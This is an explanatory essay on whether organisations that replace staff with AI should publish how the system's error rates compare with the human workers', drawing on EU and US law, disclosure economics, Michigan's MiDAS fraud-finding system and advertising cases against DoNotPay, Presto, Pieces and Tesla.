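# Should deployers disclose how their AI performs relative to the humans it replaced?

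## What a comparative disclosure is and what the law asks for now

A comparative disclosure states how well an AI system does a task and how well people do, or did, the same task. A hospital that uses software to read scans could publish the share of tumours the software misses next to the share its radiologists missed. A taxi firm with driverless cars could publish its crashes per million miles next to those of human drivers in the same city. Some organisations already publish such comparisons voluntarily, and the dispute is over whether the others should be required to.

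The question comes up whenever an organisation hands a task from people to software, which now happens often. In the first eleven months of 2026, US employers gave AI as a reason for 142,393 job cuts, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas reported in Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). An employer often knows, or could find out from its own files, whether the work has got better or worse, but the patients, passengers or claimants it serves can seldom find out.

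The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations. The developer, which EU law calls the provider, is the firm that built the system. Each tends to hold only part of the data needed for the comparison. The developer has test results for its product, but only the deployer has records of what its own staff used to get right and wrong.

Those records are used to calculate the human baseline, the measured human performance that the system is compared with. Readers of the comparison also need to know the exposure, which is the amount of activity over which errors were counted, such as miles driven or cases decided. Ten crashes in a million miles is a hundred times the crash rate of ten in a hundred million. Readers also need to know the case mix, the share of easy and hard cases in the work. A better surgeon may lose more patients than a mediocre colleague because she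 takes only the sickest.

### Use, accuracy and comparison

In an invented example, the staff of a benefits office decide 100,000 claims a year and get 5.6% of them, or 5,600, wrong. The office then installs an AI system that gets 3.0% of its decisions wrong.

The office could tell claimants that software now decides claims, which discloses only the use of AI. A claimant who knows this can ask for a person to look again, but doesn't know whether there is reason to. The office could also disclose accuracy by announcing that the system gets 3.0% of its decisions wrong. But the claimant has nothing to compare that number with, so it will alarm someone who imagines that the old clerks rarely made mistakes and reassure someone who had dealt with them. The office makes a comparative disclosure only when it publishes the 3.0% alongside the clerks' 5.6%.

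"Transparency" can mean any of the three, so a rule about one is easily mistaken for a rule about another. A bill that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed in November 2026 shows how little information a disclosure about accuracy can contain. It would have made AI platforms warn users that the information they receive may be inaccurate, as Campbell reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). The warning would have given no error rate for the AI or for a human source. Hochul objected that the bill also covered artistic and expressive content and so might breach federal free-speech protections. A duty confined to decisions about claims, loans or diagnoses would avoid much of that objection, though perhaps not all.

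The benefits office's two figures do not yet show that it has cut its errors by almost half, or that about 2,600 people a year who would once have had a wrong decision now get a right one. Readers will presumably draw both conclusions, and they may be true, but the 5.6% covers everything the staff decided, while the 3.0% covers only the decisions the system makes. The office has not said how many decisions the system makes or which claims they concern, and the result could be quite different once this is known. It also has not said who checked the decisions, or whether the checkers meant the same thing by "wrong" in both years.

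### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, which Annex I covers. Others are used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, so the invented office's system would very probably fall under Annex III if the office were in the EU.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force six days earlier and postponed the high-risk duties. The rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. One reason for the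 delay is that Europe's standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that would show developers how to comply. They had published one of these standards by October 2026.

Three articles are relevant. Article 13 governs what the developer must tell the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, which sets out the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the instructions for a high-risk system must state the level of accuracy, including its metrics, against which the developer tested and validated the system and which the deployer can expect. The developer owes this disclosure to the deployer, not to the claimants. The disclosure also contains no human baseline, and the developer could hardly provide the right one because it has not seen the benefits office's old files.

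Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs, and tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them. Under that last duty, the office would have to reveal that software was involved but would not have to disclose either error rate.

Article 27 comes closer. It requires public bodies, and some private deployers, to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. A 2024 guide from the law firm Taylor Wessing, which predates the amendments, lists the contents: the intended use, how often and for how long the deployer will use the system, whom it will affect, the specific risks, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the deployer will do if a risk materialises, including complaint procedures. A conscientious office might record under "risks"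 that its clerks had been wrong 5.6% of the time, but nothing on the list requires it to. Because the assessment precedes first use, it also cannot include the system's results on real claims, and the deployer has to revise it only if circumstances change. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. A public body such as the benefits office must also register its use of the system in an EU database and include a summary of the assessment's findings. Anyone can consult that database, except for entries in areas such as law enforcement and migration, but the summary will include a human baseline only if the assessment does.

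### Layoff notices

American layoff rules could prompt disclosure when a machine replaces people. The federal and state WARN (Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification) Acts require larger employers to give notice before a mass layoff. In March 2025, New York's labour department added a question to its form about whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick the box must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none reported AI as a cause, according to the National Law Review.

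Either AI was not behind mass layoffs in New York or employers were not admitting it. The Challenger count makes the second explanation more plausible, but it is not conclusive because it covers the whole country and a partly later period. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, attributes the lack of disclosure to vagueness. He said that until there is clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), a bill from January, would write the disclosure into the layoff statute itself. A duty to compare AI with the workers it replaced would face a similar difficulty, because somebody has to decide when an AI system has replaced anyone.

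California has been more specific. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. When AI or other automation is the whole or a substantial cause of a mass layoff, the employer's notice must list the job functions the technology will take over, and the state must publish summaries of the notices (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026). Earlier drafts went further. One would have given displaced workers at firms with more than 100 staff the first bid on other jobs there, and would have made employers report when they stopped hiring because of AI. According to the legislature's summary, even that draft did not require employers to report how well the technology did the work. The final law keeps the existing thresholds, penalties and 60-day notice period, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. A notice sent 60 days ahead may well go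 out before the system is in use.

Connecticut's rule, in force since October 2026, also links layoff notices to AI and requires companies to tell job applicants when they use AI in hiring.

Two proposals would collect data beyond the single notice. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would have companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor for a public report. New York's legislature has passed an AI Labor Information Act, and in late August 2026 its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it. Listed companies and firms with more than 50 employees would report every year on the workers they displaced because of AI, the hours they cut or added, the jobs they created and the vacancies they left unfilled, according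 to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). They would also have to state their business objectives in using AI, but not whether they had met them.

These laws and bills deal with job numbers, and none requires employers to compare an AI system's performance with that of the workers it replaced. An employer could comply with all of them even if its new system made twice as many mistakes as the staff it dismissed.

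### Reports to investors

US securities law already requires listed companies to disclose whatever is "material", roughly any fact that a reasonable investor would probably see as significantly changing the overall picture. The Investor Advisory Committee of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has recommended that companies disclose how AI affects their operations, including the layoffs it causes and spending on retraining. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor and vice chair of the committee's disclosure subcommittee, writes that the SEC must reply in writing, but that two of its members, including the chair, have publicly shown little enthusiasm for the idea.

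According to Velazquez, the recommendation would put a money value on what a company saved by making workers redundant or spent on training them. It does not call for a human baseline, and the materiality test would often exclude one anyway. He notes that many investors ask, as a rule of thumb, whether a matter could change gross profit by 0.5%. If an insurer's new system wrongly refused more claims than its old staff did, the effect might never reach that threshold, and the refusals might even raise the insurer's profit.

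Voluntary guidance is broader. The non-profit Partnership on AI's draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (July 2026) suggests that companies consider reporting AI's effects on the number and quality of jobs, the accuracy and reliability of their systems, and how effective those systems are overall. Because the draft creates no duties, it cannot require companies to report a human baseline. The comparison it is meant to support is with the company's competitors, though a claimant would more likely want to know how the system compares with the people who used to handle the claim.

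### Registers of government algorithms

Governments also deploy AI, but few have to disclose the systems they use. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, examined 135 countries and found that only 18%, about 24, require disclosure of the government's own AI systems, the weakest result among all their policy indicators. By contrast, 58% had some kind of framework on AI transparency in general. The data exclude anything adopted after 30 September 2025.

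Adams and colleagues single out three countries that do require it. Canada's federal departments must assess the impact of automated systems that affect decisions about individuals and publish information about them, and Canada also keeps a public register of the government's AI uses. A Colombian directive requires public bodies to disclose at least a system's purpose, the data it uses and who developed it. In the Netherlands, an open-government law backs a central register of algorithms, alongside a procedure for assessing their effect on fundamental rights. As described here, none of the three countries requires a comparison with human performance. Citizens mainly learn from such registers that a system exists and what it is for. Canada's directive goes a little further by requiring departments to publish information on how effectively a system meets its programme's objectives, but a department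 could comply without mentioning how its officials used to perform.

### Three positions

Sector rules on vehicle crashes and content moderation produce more performance data than anything above, but no general rule yet requires a deployer to publish how its system compares with the people it replaced. There are three main views on what to do. The first is that deployers should have a general duty to publish the comparison, because they hold figures that the people affected cannot get. The second is that deployers may stay silent, but one that advertises its system as better than people must have adequate evidence when it makes the claim. The third is that the human record is the wrong benchmark, and that the law should instead set a standard every system must meet and give individuals rights, such as an explanation and a review by a person, when a decision goes against them.

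## The case for a general duty to publish the comparison

The argument for a general duty starts from the fact that the deployer holds the figures and the people affected don't. The invented benefits office has its clerks' old files and every decision the new system has made, while a claimant has only her own letter. She may be certain that the office got her case wrong, but she can't tell how often it makes that mistake or whether the clerks made it less often. Economists call this an information asymmetry. A used-car buyer faces one too, but she can pay a mechanic to inspect the car, whereas a claimant can't inspect other claimants' files.

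The office also has little financial reason to look for claims it wrongly refused, because it keeps the money the claimants should have received.

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* for placing duties on deployers. They reason that developers of general-purpose systems can't foresee every use, while deployers are close enough to the people affected to test for harm where it occurs. They also argue that an organisation that has to disclose something must first examine it, and cite police forces that suspended or changed crime-prediction software after audits found racial disparities. Their subject is fairness between groups, but the same reasoning applies to comparing an AI with the staff it replaced.

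Supporters of a duty can also point out that the deployer has already made a comparison of some kind. An office that replaces its clerks with software has judged the software good enough to do their work. If it looked at error rates before deciding, the figures exist and would be easy to publish. If it didn't, the people affected would probably want to know that. An employer might answer that it never thought the software was as good as the staff, only cheaper. That can be a reasonable business reason, but if the software makes more wrong decisions, the employer has shifted part of the expense onto other people, and a duty would make it state how large that part is.

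### Would deployers disclose without a duty?

According to a well-known argument, the law need not intervene, because buyers will assume the worst of a firm that stays silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set it out in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose three insurers use AI to handle claims, and their systems get 2%, 6% and 10% of decisions wrong. Customers know the three rates but not which firm has which. If all three firms stay silent, customers expect the average, 6%, from each of them. This makes the best firm look worse than it is, so it publishes its 2%. Customers can now work out that the other two average 8%, so the middle firm publishes its 6% for the same reason. Customers then know that the remaining firm's rate is 10%, even if it stays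 silent. Economists call this unravelling.

Voluntary disclosure can stop halfway if it is expensive. Suppose that measuring and publishing its error rate costs a firm as much as it would lose if customers thought the rate was three percentage points higher. The best firm still publishes, because doing so lowers customers' estimate of its error rate by four points, from 6% to 2%. The middle firm would lower their estimate by only two points, from 8% to 6%, so it stays silent, and customers can't tell it from the worst firm, which also stays silent.

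The argument also requires the published figures to be true, or at least checkable. Customers have to know that the firm has the figures, since a firm that never measured its errors has no figures to withhold. They also have to draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this last condition in the laboratory.

In their game, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could show it to a receiver or keep quiet, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number, earning more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a high one. If everyone reasons as the theory assumes, senders with a 4 or a 5 will show it, because a receiver who saw nothing would otherwise guess the average, 3. Silent senders then have a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a sender with a 3 will show it too, and then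 so will a sender with a 2. A receiver who sees nothing should therefore guess 1.

In actual play, however, senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, so a sender with a poor number could do better by hiding it.

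The game was also easier than real life. Receivers knew that the sender had a number and what the possible numbers were, but few bank customers know that much about a loan system's error rate. Most people also make a given kind of claim or application too rarely to get the repeated feedback that might teach them to be suspicious. A VoxEU article on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. That is a lighter remedy than a duty to disclose, and it might be enough for insurers or banks.

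Relying on voluntary disclosure would do little for people who deal with a benefits agency. Even a claimant who correctly assumes that the agency's AI does worse than the staff it replaced can't take her claim to a competitor, so the agency loses nothing by staying silent and a better agency would gain nothing by publishing. Voluntary disclosure depends on a penalty for silence, and a public body with no rivals doesn't face one unless voters, legislators or courts impose it.

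### Michigan's fraud-detection system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was one such deployer. In October 2013 it began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find and penalise benefit fraud. MiDAS was a set of fixed rules, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020). But it took over a judgement that staff used to make, and the state later re-examined tens of thousands of its findings, which few deployers have done.

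According to the court, the agency's earlier questionnaire gave claimants facts about the allegation against them, warned them that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud, and let them answer that an overpayment was a mistake. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy hired by the state, thought the agency too lenient. It advised managers to reverse a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they saw the penalty as "too punitive on the claimant". But CSG proposed human review rather than full automation. The software would recommend a decision, an examiner would review it, and a manager would approve any departure from the recommendation.

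The agency went further with MiDAS, which compared what claimants and employers had reported. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a new questionnaire that left out the old one's facts and warning. Claimants who used the website had 10 days to reply, and those who used the post had 14. If a claimant didn't reply, the software recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even when the claimant had indicated that she gave no false information on purpose. The software could not judge intent, which is what separates fraud from a mistake.

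MiDAS then sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount. Unless the claimant appealed within 30 days, the agency could take her tax refund and then part of her wages. One plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

Some fraud findings rested on averaged wages. Employers report wages by the quarter, and when the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency lacked better information, it spread those wages evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks in which she told the agency she had no work. For one batch of cases in which staff had been involved, the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*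 (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals to averaged wages. Missing data may have made matters worse. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a failure in importing data, so that the system often accused people on incomplete information, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

The agency published its full review in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It had re-examined 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which claimants had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those findings. In the other 22,589, the computer had flagged suspected fraud and passed the case to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44%. In total, the agency reversed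 about 44,000 findings, or 70%, the figure WKAR reported in *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

The review didn't cover anything staff had decided before October 2013, so it gives no error rate for the practice that MiDAS replaced. The 44% can't serve as that baseline, or show that automation almost doubled the error rate, because the computer had started all of the cases behind it, staff could decide them with the same rules that the software used, and the cases that went to investigators may have been harder or easier than the rest. The 44% is better evidence that putting a person into an automated process does not by itself make the decisions sound.

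The agency said that in most of these reversed cases, the claimant had received money she wasn't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. Many people therefore did owe something, but they didn't owe the penalty or deserve to be called fraudsters.

### How long it took to come out

People outside the agency noticed the change before it published any error rate. *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent* (Kruth, July 2015) reported that the agency had found more than 26,000 cases of fraud in 2014, over five times the yearly average. The agency accused George Patterson, a millwright who had recorded every week of benefits in a ledger, and told him he owed $18,000. He hired a lawyer with $2,000 he had set aside for taxes, and a judge found no evidence against him. Patterson could use his records to prove that his own case was wrong, but not to learn whether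 the other cases were. Steve Gray, who ran a legal project for unemployed workers, saw client after client with similar stories and began to suspect the system itself.

In August 2015, state officials maintained that the system was saving money, speeding up the process and rooting out fraud, as Michigan Public reported in *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015). That same month, the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases by itself. The director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, ordered this because staff had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a 2021 opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, also in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. In November 2015, the US Department of Labor formally found that the automated findings had broken federal rules.

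The numbers came out slowly. A state audit in February 2016 found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed, compared with 21% of the agency's other decisions, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so neither figure shows how often the agency was right overall, but the gap between them was a bad sign. The 93% figure came out in December 2016, as Michigan Public reported in *State review* (2016), and the full results came out eight months later, almost four years after the launch.

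The courts took longer still. In February 2017 the agency announced a settlement of the first federal lawsuit, agreeing to suspend collection on the automated findings and review them (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Michigan later prohibited by law fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway. Three months later it declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money. Bauserman was the lead plaintiff in a state lawsuit, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that people in his position could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process.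 The case ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), a federal appeals court gave two officials, Moffet-Massey and a colleague, immunity from the remaining four plaintiffs' claims. The court held that no law clearly established that the agency's forms and appeal procedures were inadequate for people who, like the plaintiffs, had received notices before the agency took any money from them. It did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

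### What a published comparison would have shown

By January 2015, the agency could have made the simplest comparison by publishing its number of fraud findings for 2014 alongside those for earlier years. A fivefold rise doesn't prove that the system was wrong, because the old staff might have been missing four out of five frauds, and officials who believed that the system was rooting out fraud could have interpreted the rise that way. But publishing the comparison would have obliged them to defend that interpretation seven months before the system was switched off.

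Measuring the error rate would have settled the matter sooner. By the spring of 2014, the agency could have taken random samples of 100 automated findings and 100 that staff had made before the launch, and asked experienced examiners to decide all 200 again from the evidence. If the true reversal rate was 85%, the rate in a sample of 100 would normally have been within about seven percentage points of that. The review might have taken a few people a few weeks, and the agency could have published the results more than a year before it acted.

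It is less certain that the agency would have done it honestly. Moffet-Massey testified that apart from the occasional hiccup the system "did what we thought it was to do". Two senior officials had looked into a complaint that the agency was treating all overpayments as fraud, and according to one of them, they found that it wasn't. The other, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that nobody acted on his advice. Managers who believed in the rules could have counted every finding that followed those rules as correct and published an error rate close to zero. A duty to publish would therefore have to specify what counts as an error, and it should preferably assign the checking to someone who didn't design the system.

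A more basic doubt is whether MiDAS supports the case for comparison. An 85% reversal rate is a scandal however well the clerks had performed, and it became one without a human baseline. A duty to publish accuracy alone might have been enough. A baseline would still have helped in two ways. The agency already had the number of findings, and comparing it with the baseline would have given a warning before anyone re-examined a case. The baseline would also have tested the defence, made quite plausible by the 44% figure, that the agency's findings had always been poor and the software merely reproduced its existing practices. If so, the agency would have needed to rewrite its rules and retrain its staff, because switching off the automation would have solved only part of the problem.

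### Cost and redress

The most common worry about a general duty is its cost to small deployers. A state agency can spare a few examiners, but a letting agent who uses software to screen tenants may have no one to spare. Small deployers may also have too few cases to detect a difference. Michigan's error rate was so high that 100 cases would have exposed it, but most differences between people and software are likely to be smaller. An investigator would need about 950 decisions by the clerks and 950 by the system to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap between 5.6% and 3.0% in the invented benefits office. A letting agent who screens 300 tenants a year would need more than three years of records from before the software was introduced and as many from after, and by then the developer would have replaced the software.

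Raman and colleagues want disclosure duties that do not overburden firms with few resources, and a duty to compare could also apply only to firms above a threshold. The number and seriousness of a firm's decisions would be a better threshold than its number of employees, because a firm that has replaced its staff with software may employ very few people while deciding many cases. Small firms that use the same product could pool their results through its developer. Pooling would solve the problem of small samples, but it would hide poor results at a firm that uses a good product badly.

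A duty would also come too late for a deployer whose staff had left before anyone measured their work, unless someone could reconstruct their performance from the files. Confidentiality can limit what a deployer publishes, though it is less of a problem for error rates than for individual files.

Another objection is that figures don't help anyone by themselves. Raman and colleagues accept that transparency does not guarantee accountability where people lack context or a means of redress. A claimant who learns that the agency is wrong 85% of the time still has to appeal. But other people read the figures too. When the 93% figure came out, the congressman Sander Levin called for a review of every automated case, and the agency later credited him with drawing attention to the problem. The settlement of the federal lawsuit also required a review, so the refunds of more than $20.8 million that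 followed can't be attributed to the published figure alone.

### Freezing human practice as the standard

A deeper objection is that a compulsory comparison would make past human practice the standard. If clerks got 20% of claims wrong, a system that gets 19% wrong can pass as an improvement, and managers may lose interest in reaching 5%. The comparison could also penalise deliberate change. CSG thought Michigan's staff were too reluctant to find fraud. If CSG had been right, a better system would often have disagreed with the old decisions, and a report that counted each disagreement as an error would have made the system look worse.

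The second half of this objection is easier to answer. A deployer can measure staff and software against the same outside reference, such as a fresh decision by an independent examiner with all the evidence, instead of treating either one's decisions as the correct answers for the other. If the deployer has deliberately changed its policy, it can have examiners judge the old and new decisions under both policies and publish both results. This costs more, but it separates a change in the rules from a change in how well staff or software apply them.

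The worry about complacency is harder to dismiss. Supporters can reply that a duty to publish a comparison isn't a duty to match it, and that a legislature could require the 19% and the 20% to appear together without approving of either. But organisations tend to manage whatever figure they have to report, and "better than the staff we used to have" is easy to defend in public. The old figure also loses its meaning as the work changes. Ten years after the last clerk has left, a comparison with clerks would mostly make the software look good, and the previous year's system would be a tougher comparison. A sensible duty would therefore let deployers drop the human baseline after some years but still require them to publish their system's current error rate.

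## The case for policing only the claims deployers choose to make

A lighter rule would let deployers say nothing about how their systems compare with people, but require evidence from any that make the comparison publicly. Suppose the invented benefits office were a private insurer. It could replace its clerks with software without publishing the error rate of either. But before advertising the software as "as accurate as our best staff", it would need good evidence for the claim. This is already the law for most businesses in the United States, and regulators have used it or similar rules against several companies that sold AI as a substitute for human workers.

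### Substantiation

Substantiation is the legal requirement that advertisers have adequate evidence for a claim when they make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US law against deceptive business practices. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) explained that an objective claim implies that the advertiser has grounds for it, and that buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew there were none. A firm that guesses therefore breaks the law even if its guess is right, although the FTC often drops a case when later evidence proves the claim true.

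The amount of evidence a firm needs depends on the claim. A firm that advertises "tests prove" must have the tests. Otherwise the FTC weighs the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. An insurer that calls its chatbot more accurate than its old call centre would presumably need more evidence than one that calls it friendlier. The requirement also covers implied claims, as long as the FTC's reading of the advertisement is reasonable.

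Unlike a duty to publish, which would apply to every deployer, the requirement to have evidence for a claim applies only to firms that make one. Those firms also normally keep the evidence in their own files. The FTC asks for it privately and rarely announces an investigation before completing it, so a customer who reads that a system is "as good as a human" may never see the figures, even if they are excellent.

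The FTC used to send the same demand for evidence to many firms in an industry, in publicised "rounds". It stopped because the rounds were expensive for everyone and helped enforcement little or no more than individual requests did. Opponents of a general duty to publish can cite this experience, but it is only partly relevant because the FTC judged the rounds by how well they caught lawbreakers, not by what customers learned from them.

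### The robot lawyer

DoNotPay, a subscription service that cost $36 every two months, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". Its website credited the Los Angeles Times with calling the service "astonishingly similar" to human lawyers, but a high-school student had written those words for a section of the newspaper's website where young people post their own work.

According to the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint*, the company never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. It had no lawyers on staff or on retainer to check the quality of its documents, and its employees had not tested most of the legal features either. A subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault could describe it only in a short phrase, and the service then produced a half-page letter demanding money. DoNotPay could have run a fair test without much difficulty by giving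 the same hundred disputes to its software and to practising lawyers, then paying other lawyers to grade the results without knowing who had written which.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and tell people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the case. It also bars the company from claiming that its service operates like a human lawyer or any other professional unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as tests, studies or other evidence that draws on the expertise of professionals in the area, and that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods the profession generally accepts as accurate.

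The evidence must also be sufficient in light of everything else known on the subject, so DoNotPay can't run five tests and rely on the one that came out well. For five years after the company last uses a claim, the order requires it to keep the material it relied on and any test, study or complaint in its possession that calls the claim into question. This makes the rule enforceable, because an FTC investigator can compare the supporting evidence with the contrary evidence.

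This is a demanding standard, and a legislature that wanted a general duty to publish could reuse most of it. But it binds only DoNotPay, and the company can avoid the burden of proof by not making the comparison. The order also doesn't specify how good a lawyer the software has to match.

### What Presto meant by "intervention"

Presto Automation sold restaurants a drive-through ordering system called Presto Voice and told investors that it eliminated human order taking. The first version to use Presto's own technology, installed from September 2022, could not process any order without workers, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in the Philippines, India and elsewhere read the text and entered the order. A later version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, could complete some orders alone,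 but workers still entered about 70% of orders.

In January 2023, before any restaurant had that later version, Presto told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was consistently above 95%. It had counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. If off-site workers entered all 100 of a restaurant's orders and its staff stepped in on four, the rate would be 96% by that definition, but zero if help from any human counted as an intervention. With the later version, the broader definition would have given about 30% at best.

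The narrow definition is useful to a restaurant manager who wants to free staff for the kitchen and may care only about how often they have to pick up the headset. An investor also needs to know about the people abroad, because Presto has to pay them. One analyst covering Presto thought the rate meant that no human was involved. Defining the rate in one sentence would have prevented the mistake. Even by the narrow definition, the figure overstated how well Presto's own technology performed. When the company finally gave details in December 2023, the average across those restaurants was 85%, and only some of them reached 95%.

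In January 2023 a Presto executive objected that the company was quoting investors a figure above 95% without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected the record only after it learned that the SEC was investigating.

Securities law differs from substantiation. It prohibits untrue statements about material facts and half-truths, which leave out something investors need to understand what the company did say. Still, the SEC applied much the same idea as substantiation to an earlier period, when Presto Voice ran on another firm's technology. It found that Presto had no adequate basis for saying those units eliminated human order takers, because Presto did not know in detail how much human help they needed.

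Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC (2025) imposed no civil penalty, citing the company's cooperation and its efforts to put things right.

### Error rates and product names

Pieces Technologies sold software that drafts clinical notes, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company's claims included a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same number. A hallucination here is an incorrect or misleading statement by the software. A hospital could not tell from the numbers alone how a critical error differed from a severe one, or whether Pieces counted errors per note or per sentence.

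The Texas attorney general thought the figures "likely inaccurate" and settled with Pieces in September 2024. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the settlement requires the company to clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces paid nothing and told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its rate is accurate.

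If the rate is per note, auditors would have to check about 300,000 notes and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. The settlement makes the numbers easier to interpret, but by the law firm's description, it does not require Pieces to find out how often doctors make serious errors in notes they write themselves.

A company can also imply a comparison without giving a number. Tesla sold driver-assistance features under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and advertised a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves. An administrative law judge found the names misleading and wrote of "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026). The California DMV adopted the judge's finding in December 2025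 (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department instead gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot", and the company stopped using it in its Californian marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reported that Tesla has sued to overturn the ruling. The case was about names and a sentence of sales copy, not the crash statistics in which Tesla compares its cars with human drivers.

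### When deployers make the claim

DoNotPay, Presto, Pieces and Tesla were all selling a product. A deployer that uses AI on its own customers has less reason to advertise how well the AI works, but some advertise it anyway.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, came close to a full comparative disclosure in February 2024. After its AI assistant had handled customer service chats for a month, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company said that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, that it resolved problems more accurately, which cut repeat inquiries by 25%, and that it took less than 2 minutes, down from 11. Shares in Teleperformance, which runs call centres, fell steeply after the announcement, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

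The assistant had taken two-thirds of the chats, and the headline figures did not show whether those chats were the easy ones. In an extreme case, if two-thirds of chats had always lasted 2 minutes and the rest 29, the old average would have been 11 minutes. An assistant that took over only the short chats could then have reported a fall from 11 minutes to 2 without saving anyone any time.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He added that Klarna would invest in human support (Fortune, 2025). This was a partial reversal, since Klarna kept using AI for customer service and Siemiatkowski soon clarified that he was not abandoning it, according to *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (March, 2025).

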